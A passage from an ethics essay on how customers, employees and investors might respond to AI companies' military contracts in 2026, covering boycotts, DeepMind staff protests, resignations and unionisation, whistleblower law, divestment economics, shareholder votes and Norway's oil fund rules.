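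Switching can also reward a company for refusing, which simply quitting can't do. A supplier deciding whether to hold out against the Pentagon can now see that Anthropic gained users when it did, and that its revenue more than doubled in the following quarter. Most of that revenue came from businesses with other reasons to buy, so it wasn't a reward for refusing. But it shows that a company can refuse without being ruined, even when the government is trying to punish it.

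Customers who mean well can still choose the wrong supplier. *Consumer Responsibility and Obscurity* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2017) argues that shoppers rarely know enough to tell which product is more ethical. When electronics makers began to avoid minerals from the Democratic Republic of Congo, violence increased in many areas, because militias that had been taxing miners turned to looting farming communities. The article also cites evidence that people who believe they have bought something ethical may be less likely to give to charity afterwards. A person who moved from ChatGPT to Claude and did nothing else might have done more good by keeping ChatGPT and writing to Congress, or by giving money away.

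### Is a boycott undemocratic?

In *Is Ethical Consumerism an Impermissible Form of Vigilantism?* (2012), the philosopher Waheed Hussain argues that shoppers who use their spending to make others behave better can act like vigilantes, who enforce a private idea of justice without going through the law. These shoppers can change how society works without the debate and voting that ought to come first. He compares this to a rich person bribing politicians to spend more on healthcare for the poor. The result may be good, but the public had no proper say in it.

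He doesn't conclude that boycotts are always wrong. Fink and Schubert, in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*, quote the six conditions that he sets. In plainer words, they are:

1. The pressure doesn't take away anyone's basic liberties.
2. It aims at a reasonable idea of the common good.
3. The formal democratic process hasn't already dealt with the issue.
4. The process that guides the campaign is representative and deliberative.
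5. The campaign produces standards and arguments that could become law.
6. It tries to make the public aware of the issue and, if necessary, to get it onto the legislative agenda.

The conditions apply only to people who want to change what someone else does. A subscriber who cancels just to have no part in military work needn't meet any of them.

QuitGPT would pass some of these tests. A ban on mass surveillance could become law, and Congress had not settled the limits on military AI. The campaign does worse on representation, since its organisers chose the demands and followers could only choose whether to join. The complaint about Brockman's donations is the hardest to defend under these tests, because donating to a political campaign is lawful participation in democracy, and a boycott that punishes a company for its president's donations might discourage people from donating.

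Hussain exempts ordinary shoppers, who care only about price and quality, from all six conditions. He argues that their choices make markets work, and that markets produce enormous numbers of Pareto improvements, exchanges that leave some people better off and nobody worse off. He thinks this benefit is large enough to justify letting people shop without thinking about the common good.

Fink and Schubert reply that the exemption makes morality too easy to escape. If a boycott is so aggressive that it stops a supplier from speaking freely, the boycotters could, on Hussain's view, put themselves in the right by ceasing to care about anyone else and buying only for their own benefit. Under the exemption, the firm that halved its Claude contract owed the public no explanation if it was only protecting its own business, while a student who cancelled a $20 ChatGPT subscription in protest had six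 conditions to meet. Yet the firm had about 21,000 times the student's effect on revenue.

Their next objection is that Hussain's argument is about practices that change society, and a customer who wants to change society may not do so. One cancelled subscription may alter nothing. Purchases made for price and quality, however, have changed society a great deal, as Hussain says, by creating new kinds of work and even new towns. By his reasoning, those purchases should be subject to democratic conditions because they change society, but also exempt because they make markets work. Ethical purchases can lead to the same contradiction. People who pay more for a product that pollutes less may be reducing harm to other people, which is also the sort of benefit that justifies an exemption.

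Fink and Schubert accept that a very large boycott can act like a buyers' cartel and leave society worse off. But buyers can also band together just to force a price down, so this problem isn't unique to ethical shopping. They argue instead that protecting people from the effects of economic change is mainly the state's job, through measures such as unemployment insurance, and that consumers take on this duty only if the state fails. On this view, a person would not have to pass Hussain's tests before leaving ChatGPT, as long as the state protects the people whom a boycott might put out of work.

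Motive is the wrong test, but Hussain's deeper concern about private power doesn't depend on it. That concern resembles the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. If boycotts forced every capable AI company to stop supplying the military, a minority of customers would have overruled an elected government on how to equip its armed forces. QuitGPT came nowhere near that, and the Pentagon had a choice of suppliers throughout. Customers are also free not to buy a chatbot, so when they stop paying for one, they take away nothing the company or the government had a right to.

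## Employees

Losing an employee can hurt an AI company more than losing a customer's fee, because the employee's skills may be hard to replace. Employees are also closer than customers to military uses of the product, because they act for the company. If the Pentagon asked Google to loosen Gemini's safety settings, a Google engineer would have to make the change. Employees usually know more too, because they can see which team asked for a feature and may hear about a contract long before a journalist does.

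Secrecy weakens the second point. Google never announced its classified deal to its staff. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who had campaigned against the deal for months, learned of it from a Signal group chat, he writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Hossam Nasr, who joined Microsoft in 2021 and worked on its cloud service, Azure, says he didn't know his work was helping Israeli military operations in Gaza, according to In These Times' *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*.

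Reporters can expose a contract, but its uses may stay secret for years. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner points out that the government won't tell Google if it used Gemini in a bombing. He argues that this is no excuse, because "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". He was writing about senior colleagues who had publicly pledged not to support autonomous weapons, and the argument is fair to executives who agreed to a contract they couldn't monitor. It is harsher on a junior engineer who had no say. That engineer can know that Google supplies the model for any lawful purpose and has no veto over its use. If supplying it on those terms is reckless, the engineer knowingly contributes to the recklessness, but may not know about any particular unlawful strike.

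The first point is weaker for work on a shared model. An engineer who improves the way Gemini reads long documents is working for Google, but not on a military task. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that "the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways". The engineer's work is still connected to military use, since officers would get the improvement along with everyone else, but the connection is much the same whether the engineer supports the Pentagon deal, opposes it or has never heard of it. Other employees work on tasks with no military aim, and one of them became the best-known objector of 2026.

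### Sofia Liguori

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, joined DeepMind in London in May 2023. She worked on AI to help power grids route electricity with less waste, on a team that looked for beneficial uses of the technology. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that she knew "nothing" about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel, when she was hired. She learned more about it during maternity leave, while watching the war in Gaza.

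When she returned in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues to ask how they could do "AI for good" without discussing Nimbus. A senior manager refused her request to raise it at a team meeting. She posted news articles in internal channels, and says the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a rule against aggressive language. In April 2026 she and more than 600 colleagues petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to turn down the Pentagon. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped work the day after the deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned on 20 October.

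Her open letter urged colleagues to "stay human". She wrote that she no longer believed AI would do society more good than harm, and that AI which decarbonises grids and protects ecosystems belonged to "a fantasy world". She gave a more personal reason in interviews, telling Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026) that projects like hers were "ethics washing" and calling her work the "nice face of the devil".

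The charge of ethics washing implies that even employees who do good work can be complicit, because a company can point to its climate work when it recruits staff or answers critics, which helps protect everything else it does. This is probably partly right, especially for a team whose purpose is to find good uses for AI. But the argument applies to any decent project at a company that does wrong elsewhere, and the better the project, the more it protects the company. It would be strange if Google became less guilty by dropping its work on power grids and keeping its military contracts. The fault seems to lie more with executives who use good work as cover than with the engineers who do it.

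Her other reasons don't depend on complicity. Someone could think the race to build general-purpose AI is harmful even if no army used it. Liguori also said her disgust with Google had reached a level incompatible with staying, which is a reason of integrity like the one Williams gave George for refusing the chemical weapons job. Leaving for that reason can be reasonable even if a grid engineer is barely complicit or not complicit at all, as most of the philosophers' accounts suggest. It can also be reasonable without hurting the military, and Liguori's resignation probably didn't, since her work was on electricity.

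### Employees who defend the work

The most prominent defence from inside Google comes from Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he has argued that the company needs to work with governments so that democratic values win out. He also prefers a seat at the table to formal guarantees, because someone with a seat can help decide safety questions as they come up. Nolan reported that Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.

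Engineers who support their company's military work have little reason to write open letters, because the company is already doing what they want. They can still make a strong case, since the arguments for supplying an army, such as deterrence and the duty to equip soldiers well, apply to the people who build the tools as much as to the company. If those arguments are right, refusing the work could lead to deaths.

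Turner accepts part of this argument. His proposal to Google would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control but allowed uses such as missile defence. He objects that a company can help democracies without accepting every demand a government makes. He also doubts that taking part in the decisions achieves much, since Hassabis took part throughout and the classified deal still contained no binding limits. Hassabis may have averted something worse, as Turner allows, but the executives who make this argument are the ones who could offer evidence for it, and they haven't published any.

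Secrecy usually prevents employees who object to military work from proving that the Pentagon has misused Gemini, but it also prevents supporters from knowing that their work protects civilians or deters a war. Both groups have to rely on the Pentagon's record and the terms of the contract.

Nobody knows how many employees are on each side. *In These Times*, which sympathises with the protesters, describes them as a small fraction of the tech workforce. But employees who didn't sign a letter may not have known about it. According to 凤凰网, Liguori also told the BBC that people at Google fear that speaking out would hurt their careers.

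### Project Maven

Later campaigns try to repeat the 2018 employee protest at Google. The company was helping the Pentagon's Project Maven to analyse drone footage with AI, and many employees found out through news reports. Roughly 4,000, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, signed a petition asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology", and several resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out weapons designed mainly to injure people, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. It also dropped a bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract that year.

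Google's staff deserve most of the credit for the company's withdrawal from Project Maven. Its leaders resisted at first but changed course as the protest grew, and no other pressure explains the change nearly as well. The effect on the military was much smaller, because Maven continued with other suppliers and became the system that American commanders used in Iran.

The principles lasted less than seven years, until 4 February 2025, when Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new ones without the bans on weapons and surveillance. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), Google cited global competition in AI and the need for companies and governments to cooperate on national security. The employees had won a policy that the company could change without asking them.

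The protest hurt Google's standing with some Pentagon officials for longer than the policy lasted. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that they were still reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped Maven eight years earlier. A supplier that has withdrawn once is a riskier choice, even if its principles have since changed.

### The letters of 2026

Turner tried to use that reluctance. In late February, as the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits, he gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project. He reasoned that Google would hardly notice if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but couldn't ignore losing a few people it would struggle to replace, or perhaps even one. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons. Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic Pentagon clash Google employees write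 to company* reported that he had also written publicly that mass surveillance violates the US Constitution.

On 9 March Dean joined other Google and OpenAI employees in signing the court brief that supported Anthropic. The *New York Times* reported that this added to some officials' worries that Google might back out again, and Turner thinks it helped to stall the negotiations. The following week Turner met Dean for lunch and brought a 25-page framework. It proposed a seven-seat review body that could cause delays of no more than ten days, with two seats for the cloud division that sells to the military. Turner later sent the framework to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, but Turner never heard their verdict.

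On 27 April, organisers published the letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes the letter's warning that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes". Google signed the deal anyway. The letter eventually gathered about a quarter as many signatures as the Maven petition. Staff may have delayed the deal by some weeks, but there is no sign that they improved it.

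Turner believes Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave, and guesses that he never made the threat. Dean had left Google by early August, but no public evidence connects his departure to the Pentagon. Turner's theory is untested but plausible, because a threat to leave from someone irreplaceable puts far more pressure on a company than a signature does.

OpenAI's staff had more success, since they can claim some of the credit for their company's tighter surveillance clause. Their campaign had an advantage over the one at Google because OpenAI had announced its deal and had to defend it in public.

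### The union at DeepMind

On 5 May, a week after news of Google's deal broke, DeepMind staff in London launched a bid for what would be the first union at a leading AI lab. In a vote of Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind, 98% backed the bid (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Staff who had not joined the union did not vote. If successful, the bid would secure representation for around 1,000 employees.

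They want Google to stop supplying the US and Israeli militaries, restore the 2018 pledge, set up an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. The CWU has talked of research strikes, in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

After months of meetings with Google produced no agreement, the CWU and a second union, Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee on 12 November to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). The committee is the British body that settles such disputes. A CWU official accused the company of treating the request as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and had listened to staff who opposed a union as well as those who wanted one. On 1 December, organisers expected a vote soon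 among about 1,200 staff and hoped that more than half would take part (Steinhorn, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026).

Google has also agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices. The campaign can't claim much credit for that, because a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

Even a clear win in the ballot would not end the military contracts. The statutory procedure requires a British employer to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, so a right to refuse military work would still need Google's agreement. But a union would make that agreement more likely because it can organise a strike. Google would find it much harder to replace 600 engineers who refuse a task together than one engineer, whose work a colleague could take over.

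### Microsoft and the Israeli military

After Nasr learned how the Israeli military was using Azure, he helped found a staff group called No Azure for Apartheid. In late October 2024 he organised a vigil on Microsoft's campus for Palestinians killed in Gaza. The company dismissed him by phone the next day. Microsoft dismissed more protesters in 2025, including people who disrupted company events or staged a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith.

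In August 2025 the *Guardian* and its partners reported, partly from leaked Microsoft documents, that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and in September it cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

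This is the only case here in which a large supplier stopped serving a military customer over a specific misuse. The journalists deserve most of the credit. Smith thanked the *Guardian* and explained that its sources had information Microsoft couldn't get because it doesn't look at customers' data. The protests had kept attention on the subject for almost a year and probably made the report harder for Microsoft to ignore, but they hadn't persuaded the company to act before it appeared. Whoever leaked the documents may have achieved more than any of the public protests. The practical effect is less certain, since the *Guardian* also reported that the unit had quickly moved the recordings and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

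### Resignations and the gagging clause

Turner left DeepMind on 9 June. Three days later, Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director had quit over the Pentagon contracts, describing the decision as "unavoidable". Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, resigned in early October, a few weeks before Liguori. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was inadequate for military and classified uses. The BBC also reported that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, but gave no total.

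None of these resignations has changed the Pentagon deal. Google responded that it reviews public-sector contracts against its policies and gives staff safe ways to raise concerns.

DeepMind's British contracts banned employees from criticising Google for life. Liguori broke this clause by speaking to reporters, and colleagues then found it in their own contracts. In early November, about two weeks after she resigned, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. New hires will no longer face the restriction after they leave, but existing contracts remain unchanged, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

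Staff deserve nearly all the credit for this. It was also an easy concession for Google, since suing a young mother for criticising a weapons deal would have badly damaged its reputation. It could still matter, because former employees who can speak freely are one of the few sources outsiders have on how a secret contract works. But until Google writes the change into existing contracts, its promise is no firmer than its 2018 principles were.

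### Refusing a task and speaking out

Refusing a particular task often fits an employee's objection better than resigning. An engineer who objects to targeting software but not to spare parts could ask for a transfer and keep the job. If the manager says no, the employee has little legal protection. British law has no general right to refuse lawful work on moral grounds, although discrimination law can protect a sincere pacifist from some kinds of mistreatment. Most private employers in the United States can dismiss staff for any reason the law doesn't forbid, with exceptions for people who refuse to break the law. Employers must also try to accommodate religious objections.

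The US Supreme Court considered a similar refusal in *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981). Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, quit his job at a foundry when his employer moved him to a department that made tank turrets. He said he would have been willing to make steel that might end up in weapons, but not the weapons themselves. Indiana refused him unemployment benefits, partly because this distinction looked inconsistent. The Court ruled for Thomas, holding that judges shouldn't decide whether a sincere believer's distinction is reasonable. An AI engineer who will train a general-purpose model but won't adapt it for targeting makes almost the same distinction. The ruling covered only unemployment benefits and did not give Thomas a right to keep his job while refusing the work.

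Whistleblowers have stronger protection, but only for some disclosures. Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who reasonably believe that the information they reveal shows a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety, and that revealing it is in the public interest. A contract can't override this, so even Google's lifetime clause couldn't lawfully have stopped an employee from revealing evidence of a crime. The protection is narrower for workers who go to the press rather than to a regulator, and it usually doesn't apply if the disclosure is itself a crime, as revealing classified material can be.

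The Act also does little for someone who objects that a lawful contract is immoral. Liguori argued in her defence that talking about facts isn't criticism, which may be good ethics but could easily have failed in court. She told Breese she had always been prepared to be dismissed, but that being sued by Google was "different".

### Staff who can't easily leave

Turner wrote that he was unemployed and that leaving had not been a hard decision. Leaving would be much harder for some of his former colleagues. A foreign engineer on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Britain usually gives sponsored workers about as long.

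Suppose two engineers do identical work on a targeting tool that an army uses unlawfully. One is a citizen with two years' savings, and the other is on an H-1B visa and has two children in an American school. They contribute equally to the wrong, and neither is acting at gunpoint, so both are complicit. But the second engineer has a much stronger reason to stay. If she resigns, her children may lose their home, school and friends within two months, while the company may need only a few weeks to replace her. George, the unemployed chemist, had a similar reason to take the weapons job.

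An engineer whose visa depends on her employer has less excuse for building a military AI tool the longer she stays. She can look for another sponsor while still employed, ask for a transfer or join a union, and a well-paid engineer can often save enough in a few years to leave. If she has done none of this after five years, her visa no longer explains why she is still building the tool.

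## Investors

Investors can leave an AI company far more easily than employees can. Selling a listed share takes seconds and doesn't put anyone's visa at risk, and the investor can put the money straight into another company. But the sale doesn't change how much money the AI company has, because another investor buys the share. Investors give a company money only when they buy new shares from it or lend to it.

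### New shares and old ones

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, nearly all the money from the share sale went to the company, and the rest went to existing shareholders. The offering priced on 18 November consisted of 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81.3 billion (Anthropic 2026). The company sold 956.4 million of them for $79.4 billion, and existing shareholders sold the other 23.6 million for just under $2 billion. The banks running the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million shares, all from the company. The final figures show that the company received $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion that buyers paid, or about 98%, before fees (Anthropic 2026).

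Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of new shares at the same price. Three of them, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, also have agreements to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. Anyone who has bought there since owns an identical share, but their purchase has given Anthropic no money.

Anthropic did not urgently need the money from its offering. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion before the offering and still had $131 billion, although it had also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. The Pentagon had recently stopped using Claude, so people who bought shares in the offering are less closely connected to American air strikes than the earlier investors who helped pay for the models the Pentagon used.

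Buyers of old shares can still help a company indirectly. Mildenberger (2019), in *Investing and Intentions in Financial Markets*, reports an argument by the philosopher William Irvine that demand for old shares encourages companies to issue new ones. To raise $10 billion, a company has to issue 100 million new shares at $100 each but about 111 million at $90, which leaves its existing owners with a smaller part of the profits. Everyone who holds the shares helps to keep the price up. But one saver's effect on the price is too small to notice, so this argument faces the objection that one person makes no difference.

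### Why shareholders might be responsible

Martin Sandbu, a philosopher and financial journalist, argued in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2012 that the two most obvious reasons for holding investors responsible fail, but that a less obvious one succeeds. He imagines a burglar who needs money for tools. You could lend him the money at a fixed rate of interest, like someone who owns a company's bonds. Or you could provide it in return for the loot that remains after he has paid himself a wage, which would make you more like a shareholder. Either way you seem to share the blame, and Sandbu asks why.

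Perhaps you are to blame because your money enabled the burglaries. But a large company raises money from thousands of investors, and it could still do wrong if any one of them had not invested. People who buy shares from other investors give the company no money. Investors might still enable the wrong as a group, since new shares are more attractive when people know they can resell them. Sandbu thinks this has the absurd consequence that people who bought BP shares directly from the company decades ago would be more responsible for its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico than the people who owned the shares during the spill.

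Sandbu argues against the view that investors are to blame because they benefit. He points out that many investors profit by reselling their shares and may never receive a payment from the company. People can also gain or lose with a company without being responsible for it. Someone who sells insurance against BP failing to repay its debts loses money if BP collapses, much as a lender does, but it would be strange to hold the insurer as responsible as the lender. A defender of the view could answer that only investors have a legal claim on the company. Sandbu thinks this answer abandons the view, because the legal relationship would then make investors responsible, whether or not they benefit.

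He therefore changes the example. The burglar now sells thousands of small notes that people can trade, each promising a share of the loot. You buy one for a cent from an earlier holder, hoping to resell it. You haven't enabled any burglary and may never receive any loot, yet there still seems to be something wrong with what you did. Sandbu's explanation is that the burglar is now acting partly on your behalf. He thinks the same is true of companies:

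1. Investors are responsible for a company's wrongs to the degree that the company acts on their behalf.
2. A company acts on behalf of its shareholders, because its founders jointly authorised a board to decide for them, and anyone who buys a share takes over the founders' position. Creditors only have a contract with it.
3. Shareholders are therefore more responsible than creditors.

Shareholders can be committed to a board's decision without knowing what it will be. Sandbu borrows an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, in which Peter and Rita agree that Rita will choose their holiday. Peter is then committed to going wherever she chooses, even before he knows where that is. Sandbu allows that a company's wrongs could be so serious that even its bondholders ought to sell.

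Sandbu notes that an early report on ethical rules for Norway's oil fund suggested that complicity might depend on whether the fund held shares or bonds, but that policymakers eventually decided to treat the two alike.

Sandbu's account has an odd result for AI companies. If a bank lent Google $5 billion for a data centre that runs a targeting tool, a dentist with ten Google shares would be complicit in an unlawful strike and the bank much less so, although the bank paid for the machines. Sandbu seems to dismiss enabling too quickly. He is right that one small investor rarely enables anything, but the seven companies that bought Anthropic's new shares put in $3.7 billion each on average, and a start-up's first backers may decide whether it survives. Responsibility could rest on both the amount an investor gives a company and the company's authority to act for its shareholders. The bank would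 then be responsible mainly because of its loan, and the dentist, very slightly, as a shareholder.

Anthropic is a difficult case for Sandbu. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against its public mission and the interests of the people its conduct affects. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one special share with no claim on profits gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The company had therefore settled who would make the decisions before anyone bought shares in the offering. Sandbu could reply that the buyers accepted this when they bought their shares, just as Peter accepted Rita's choice. But Peter could have changed his mind and argued with Rita, whereas the new shareholders can't outvote the founders.

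Sandbu deliberately leaves aside investors who don't know what they own. Gilbert's account requires people to show one another that they are ready to act together, and someone who chose "global shares" on a pension form has hardly done that.

Mildenberger thinks that an investor's intentions also matter. He gives the example of a company that dumps nuclear waste in the sea and distinguishes four kinds of shareholder:

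- one who wants the waste in the sea
- one who doesn't want it there but supports the dumping because it raises profits
- one who only foresees that the investment will help the company do it
- one who has no idea

Mildenberger also imagines a fund that buys heavily into a technology company to encourage its plans to make weapons. The company drops the plans, but he thinks the fund has still done something questionable. That seems right if making the weapons would have been wrong. But if the weapons were for a country defending itself, the fund would have been encouraging something good, even if it also wanted the profits.

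### What selling shares achieves

Mildenberger cites a survey in which 84% of ethical investors said they wanted to avoid harmful companies and 73% said they wanted to support companies that do good. Selling the shares is enough for an investor who only wants to avoid owning part of a military supplier. It changes what the supplier does only if it hurts the company or its managers.

The usual theory is that selling a company's shares raises its cost of capital, the return that investors demand for putting up money. When some investors refuse to hold a share, the others have to hold more of it, and they want extra return for the extra risk. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, the finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculate the size of this effect, which depends on how much of all invested wealth belongs to investors who refuse the shares, how much of the market the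 targeted companies make up, and how closely their returns follow those of other companies. If the returns follow closely, investors who avoid the shares lose little, but those who buy them take on little extra risk, so they want little extra return.

This simplified version of the calculation uses invented but plausible figures. Suppose the AI suppliers that some investors avoid make up 25% of the stock market, the correlation between their returns and the rest of the market's is 0.9, and shares earn 5 percentage points a year more than safe assets. The extra return is then roughly 5% × 0.25 × (1 − 0.9²), times the ratio of the wealth of investors who refuse the shares to the wealth of those who don't.

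| Share of all wealth that refuses | Extra return investors demand | Extra yearly cost of raising $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.005 percentage points | $5 million |
| 10% | 0.026 percentage points | $26 million |
| 50% | 0.24 percentage points | $240 million |
| 80% | 0.95 percentage points | $950 million |

If a military contract earned a company $200 million a year, investors holding nearly half of the world's invested wealth would have to refuse to own its shares before the company could break even by dropping the contract.

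Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that divestment at the level they observed changes the cost of capital by less than 0.005 percentage points. They calculate that ethical investors would need to own more than 80% of all wealth to raise it by a full percentage point. They also could not detect any effect when companies joined or left an index of ethical American shares. They conclude that investors who want to change companies should keep their shares and use their votes.

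This is strong evidence about large listed companies but weaker evidence about start-ups, which may have only a handful of possible backers. If one refuses to invest, the company may have to accept worse terms or give up the project. The calculation also leaves out embarrassment to the company. A famous fund's public sale of its shares can attract journalists and worry employees, even if the share price doesn't move.

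Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier (2022), in *Socially Responsible Divestment*, ask what an investor should do if the threat to sell does work. In their theoretical model, refusing to invest in a harmful company leaves it with less capital, which limits the harm but gives its managers no reason to reform. Promising to invest if the company reforms gives them a reason, but the investment also helps the company grow, which increases whatever harm remains. The investor can't make binding promises about later trades, so managers must guess whether it will invest after they reform. They reform only if the investor cares a moderate amount about the harm. If it cares too much, they expect it to stay away even after they reform, so they have no reason to do so.

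On this model, a pacifist fund that would never own a military supplier gives Google no reason to tighten a clause in its Pentagon contract. A fund that says it will reinvest if Google can veto unlawful uses gives it a small reason. But no data support the model, and the effect depends on the fund being large enough to matter to Google.

### Votes

Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compare selling shares with voting in *Exit versus Voice* (2022), also a theoretical model. If most investors care even slightly about other people, voting leads to the best result for society, while selling does so only if everyone cares a lot. If most investors are purely selfish, selling works better, though usually neither works perfectly.

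Voting to drop a harmful contract can take very little altruism. Suppose dropping a reckless military contract would cost a company $100 million in profits and prevent harm to civilians worth $300 million, assuming such harm can be priced. A shareholder who owns 0.001% of the company would lose $1,000, while society as a whole would gain $200 million. A shareholder with the deciding vote would drop the contract if they valued a dollar to other people at more than 1/2,000 of a cent to themselves. If they sold their shares instead, they would have a less balanced portfolio, but less scrupulous investors would buy the shares and the contract would continue.

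This works only if shareholders agree that the contract does more harm than good. Those who think it protects soldiers and deters attacks would vote to keep it, and might be right. It also works only if the votes count. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes Anthropic's warning that holders of its public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Those shares together can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote. However, if most of the founders can't agree, their special share follows the public's vote.

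Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a similar structure, in which the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin control just over half the votes. If they hold 51% and oppose a resolution that gets 25% of all votes, it fails badly even though most of the other shareholders' votes (25 of 49 percentage points) were in favour. Outside shareholders can therefore use votes at Alphabet to show what they think, but not to force the founders to do anything.

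Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling founder, but most American shareholder resolutions are only advisory. Those relevant to military AI have mostly asked companies for reports. In 2019 Amazon's shareholders voted on Rekognition, the face-recognition software it was selling to police. A proposal to stop selling it to governments got about 2% of the votes, while one asking for an independent study of its risks got about 28%. Shareholders seem much more willing to ask for information than to stop a sale. In December 2024 Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal for a report on the risks of developing weapons, when the company was making combat headsets for the US Army. A year later they rejected a proposal for a report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights problems, even though Norway's oil fund supported it.

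Campaigners usually present these proposals as protecting investors' money, since many fund managers have a legal duty to put their clients' financial interests first. Open MIC's *Investors at War with Tech Firms on AI* quotes the campaign group's deputy director, Audrey Mocle, who warned of indictments, sanctions, lawsuits and reputational damage. But refusing military work also carries financial risks, as Anthropic found when the Pentagon blacklisted it, so a fund manager who thinks only about money could reasonably vote either way.

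### Norway's oil fund

Norway invests its oil and gas income in the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, which owns shares in more than 7,000 companies. The central bank, Norges Bank, runs the fund. Parliament wants it to earn good returns and to avoid companies that cause or contribute to serious violations of ethical norms. A Council on Ethics investigated companies and recommended which ones to exclude, and Norges Bank made the decisions.

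In August 2025 the fund excluded Caterpillar, the American machinery maker, and sold a stake worth about $2 billion. The Council had found that Israeli forces were using Caterpillar bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property unlawfully and that the company had done nothing to prevent it. This is close to the charge of reckless supply, because the Council blamed Caterpillar for selling without precautions rather than for wanting the destruction. The US State Department objected to the decision.

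The same reasoning could apply to much larger holdings. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet all sell cloud services to the Israeli state, and Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister and a former head of NATO, warned that the rules could force the fund to sell its shares in them. On 4 November parliament asked the government to review the rules. Three days later the government suspended new exclusions, as the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025) explains. The Council could still look for companies that broke the guidelines, but could only pass their names to Norges Bank, which would talk to the companies and vote as a shareholder. The bank could still sell shares as an ordinary investment decision.

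Stoltenberg said that it had become "increasingly difficult to draw a clear line" around what counts as contributing to a violation. The committee's instructions mention long supply chains and the blurring of military and civilian technology, which is a fair description of general-purpose models. The government's statement relied on this difficulty, while Stoltenberg's warning was about the cost of selling Microsoft. These are different reasons for keeping the shares. If the companies don't contribute to violations, the fund has no ethical reason to sell. If they do, the cost of selling may still outweigh the complicity, but the fund would be knowingly keeping shares in companies that contribute to violations.

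Critics also said the suspension reduced the fund's influence. Cecilie Hellestveit, a former member of the Council, said nine months later that Norway had lost power as a champion of ethical investment (Gjerde and Andreassen 2026, *Mener Etikkrådet har blitt tannløst*).

The committee reported on 15 October 2026. *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), published by NHH, the business school where one committee member teaches, summarises the proposals. The committee proposes that the fund avoid companies where there is "an unacceptable risk that they contribute to" serious ethical breaches or are responsible for them. Under that test the Council doesn't need to prove that a company's product caused a particular wrong. This matters for military AI because secrecy would usually make such proof impossible.

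Under the committee's proposal, the Council would still judge the risk but would no longer recommend a remedy. Norges Bank would choose the remedy, normally putting pressure on the company first and excluding it only if that failed. This separates the question of whether someone is complicit from the question of whether they have good enough reason to carry on, as philosophers also do. The Council could conclude that Microsoft contributes to violations without forcing a sale that would reshape the whole fund.

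Norges Bank's main job is to earn money, so the danger is that it will always choose the milder remedy. In *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, Tveitdal (2026) reports that the committee would let financial considerations override ethical ones. The Nordic Center for Sustainable Finance argued that this would in practice weaken the fund's climate rules, and the same could happen to its rules on war. The committee wants the bank to keep publishing exclusions and the reasons for them. This is a useful safeguard, but private talks with a company leave the public with much less to check.

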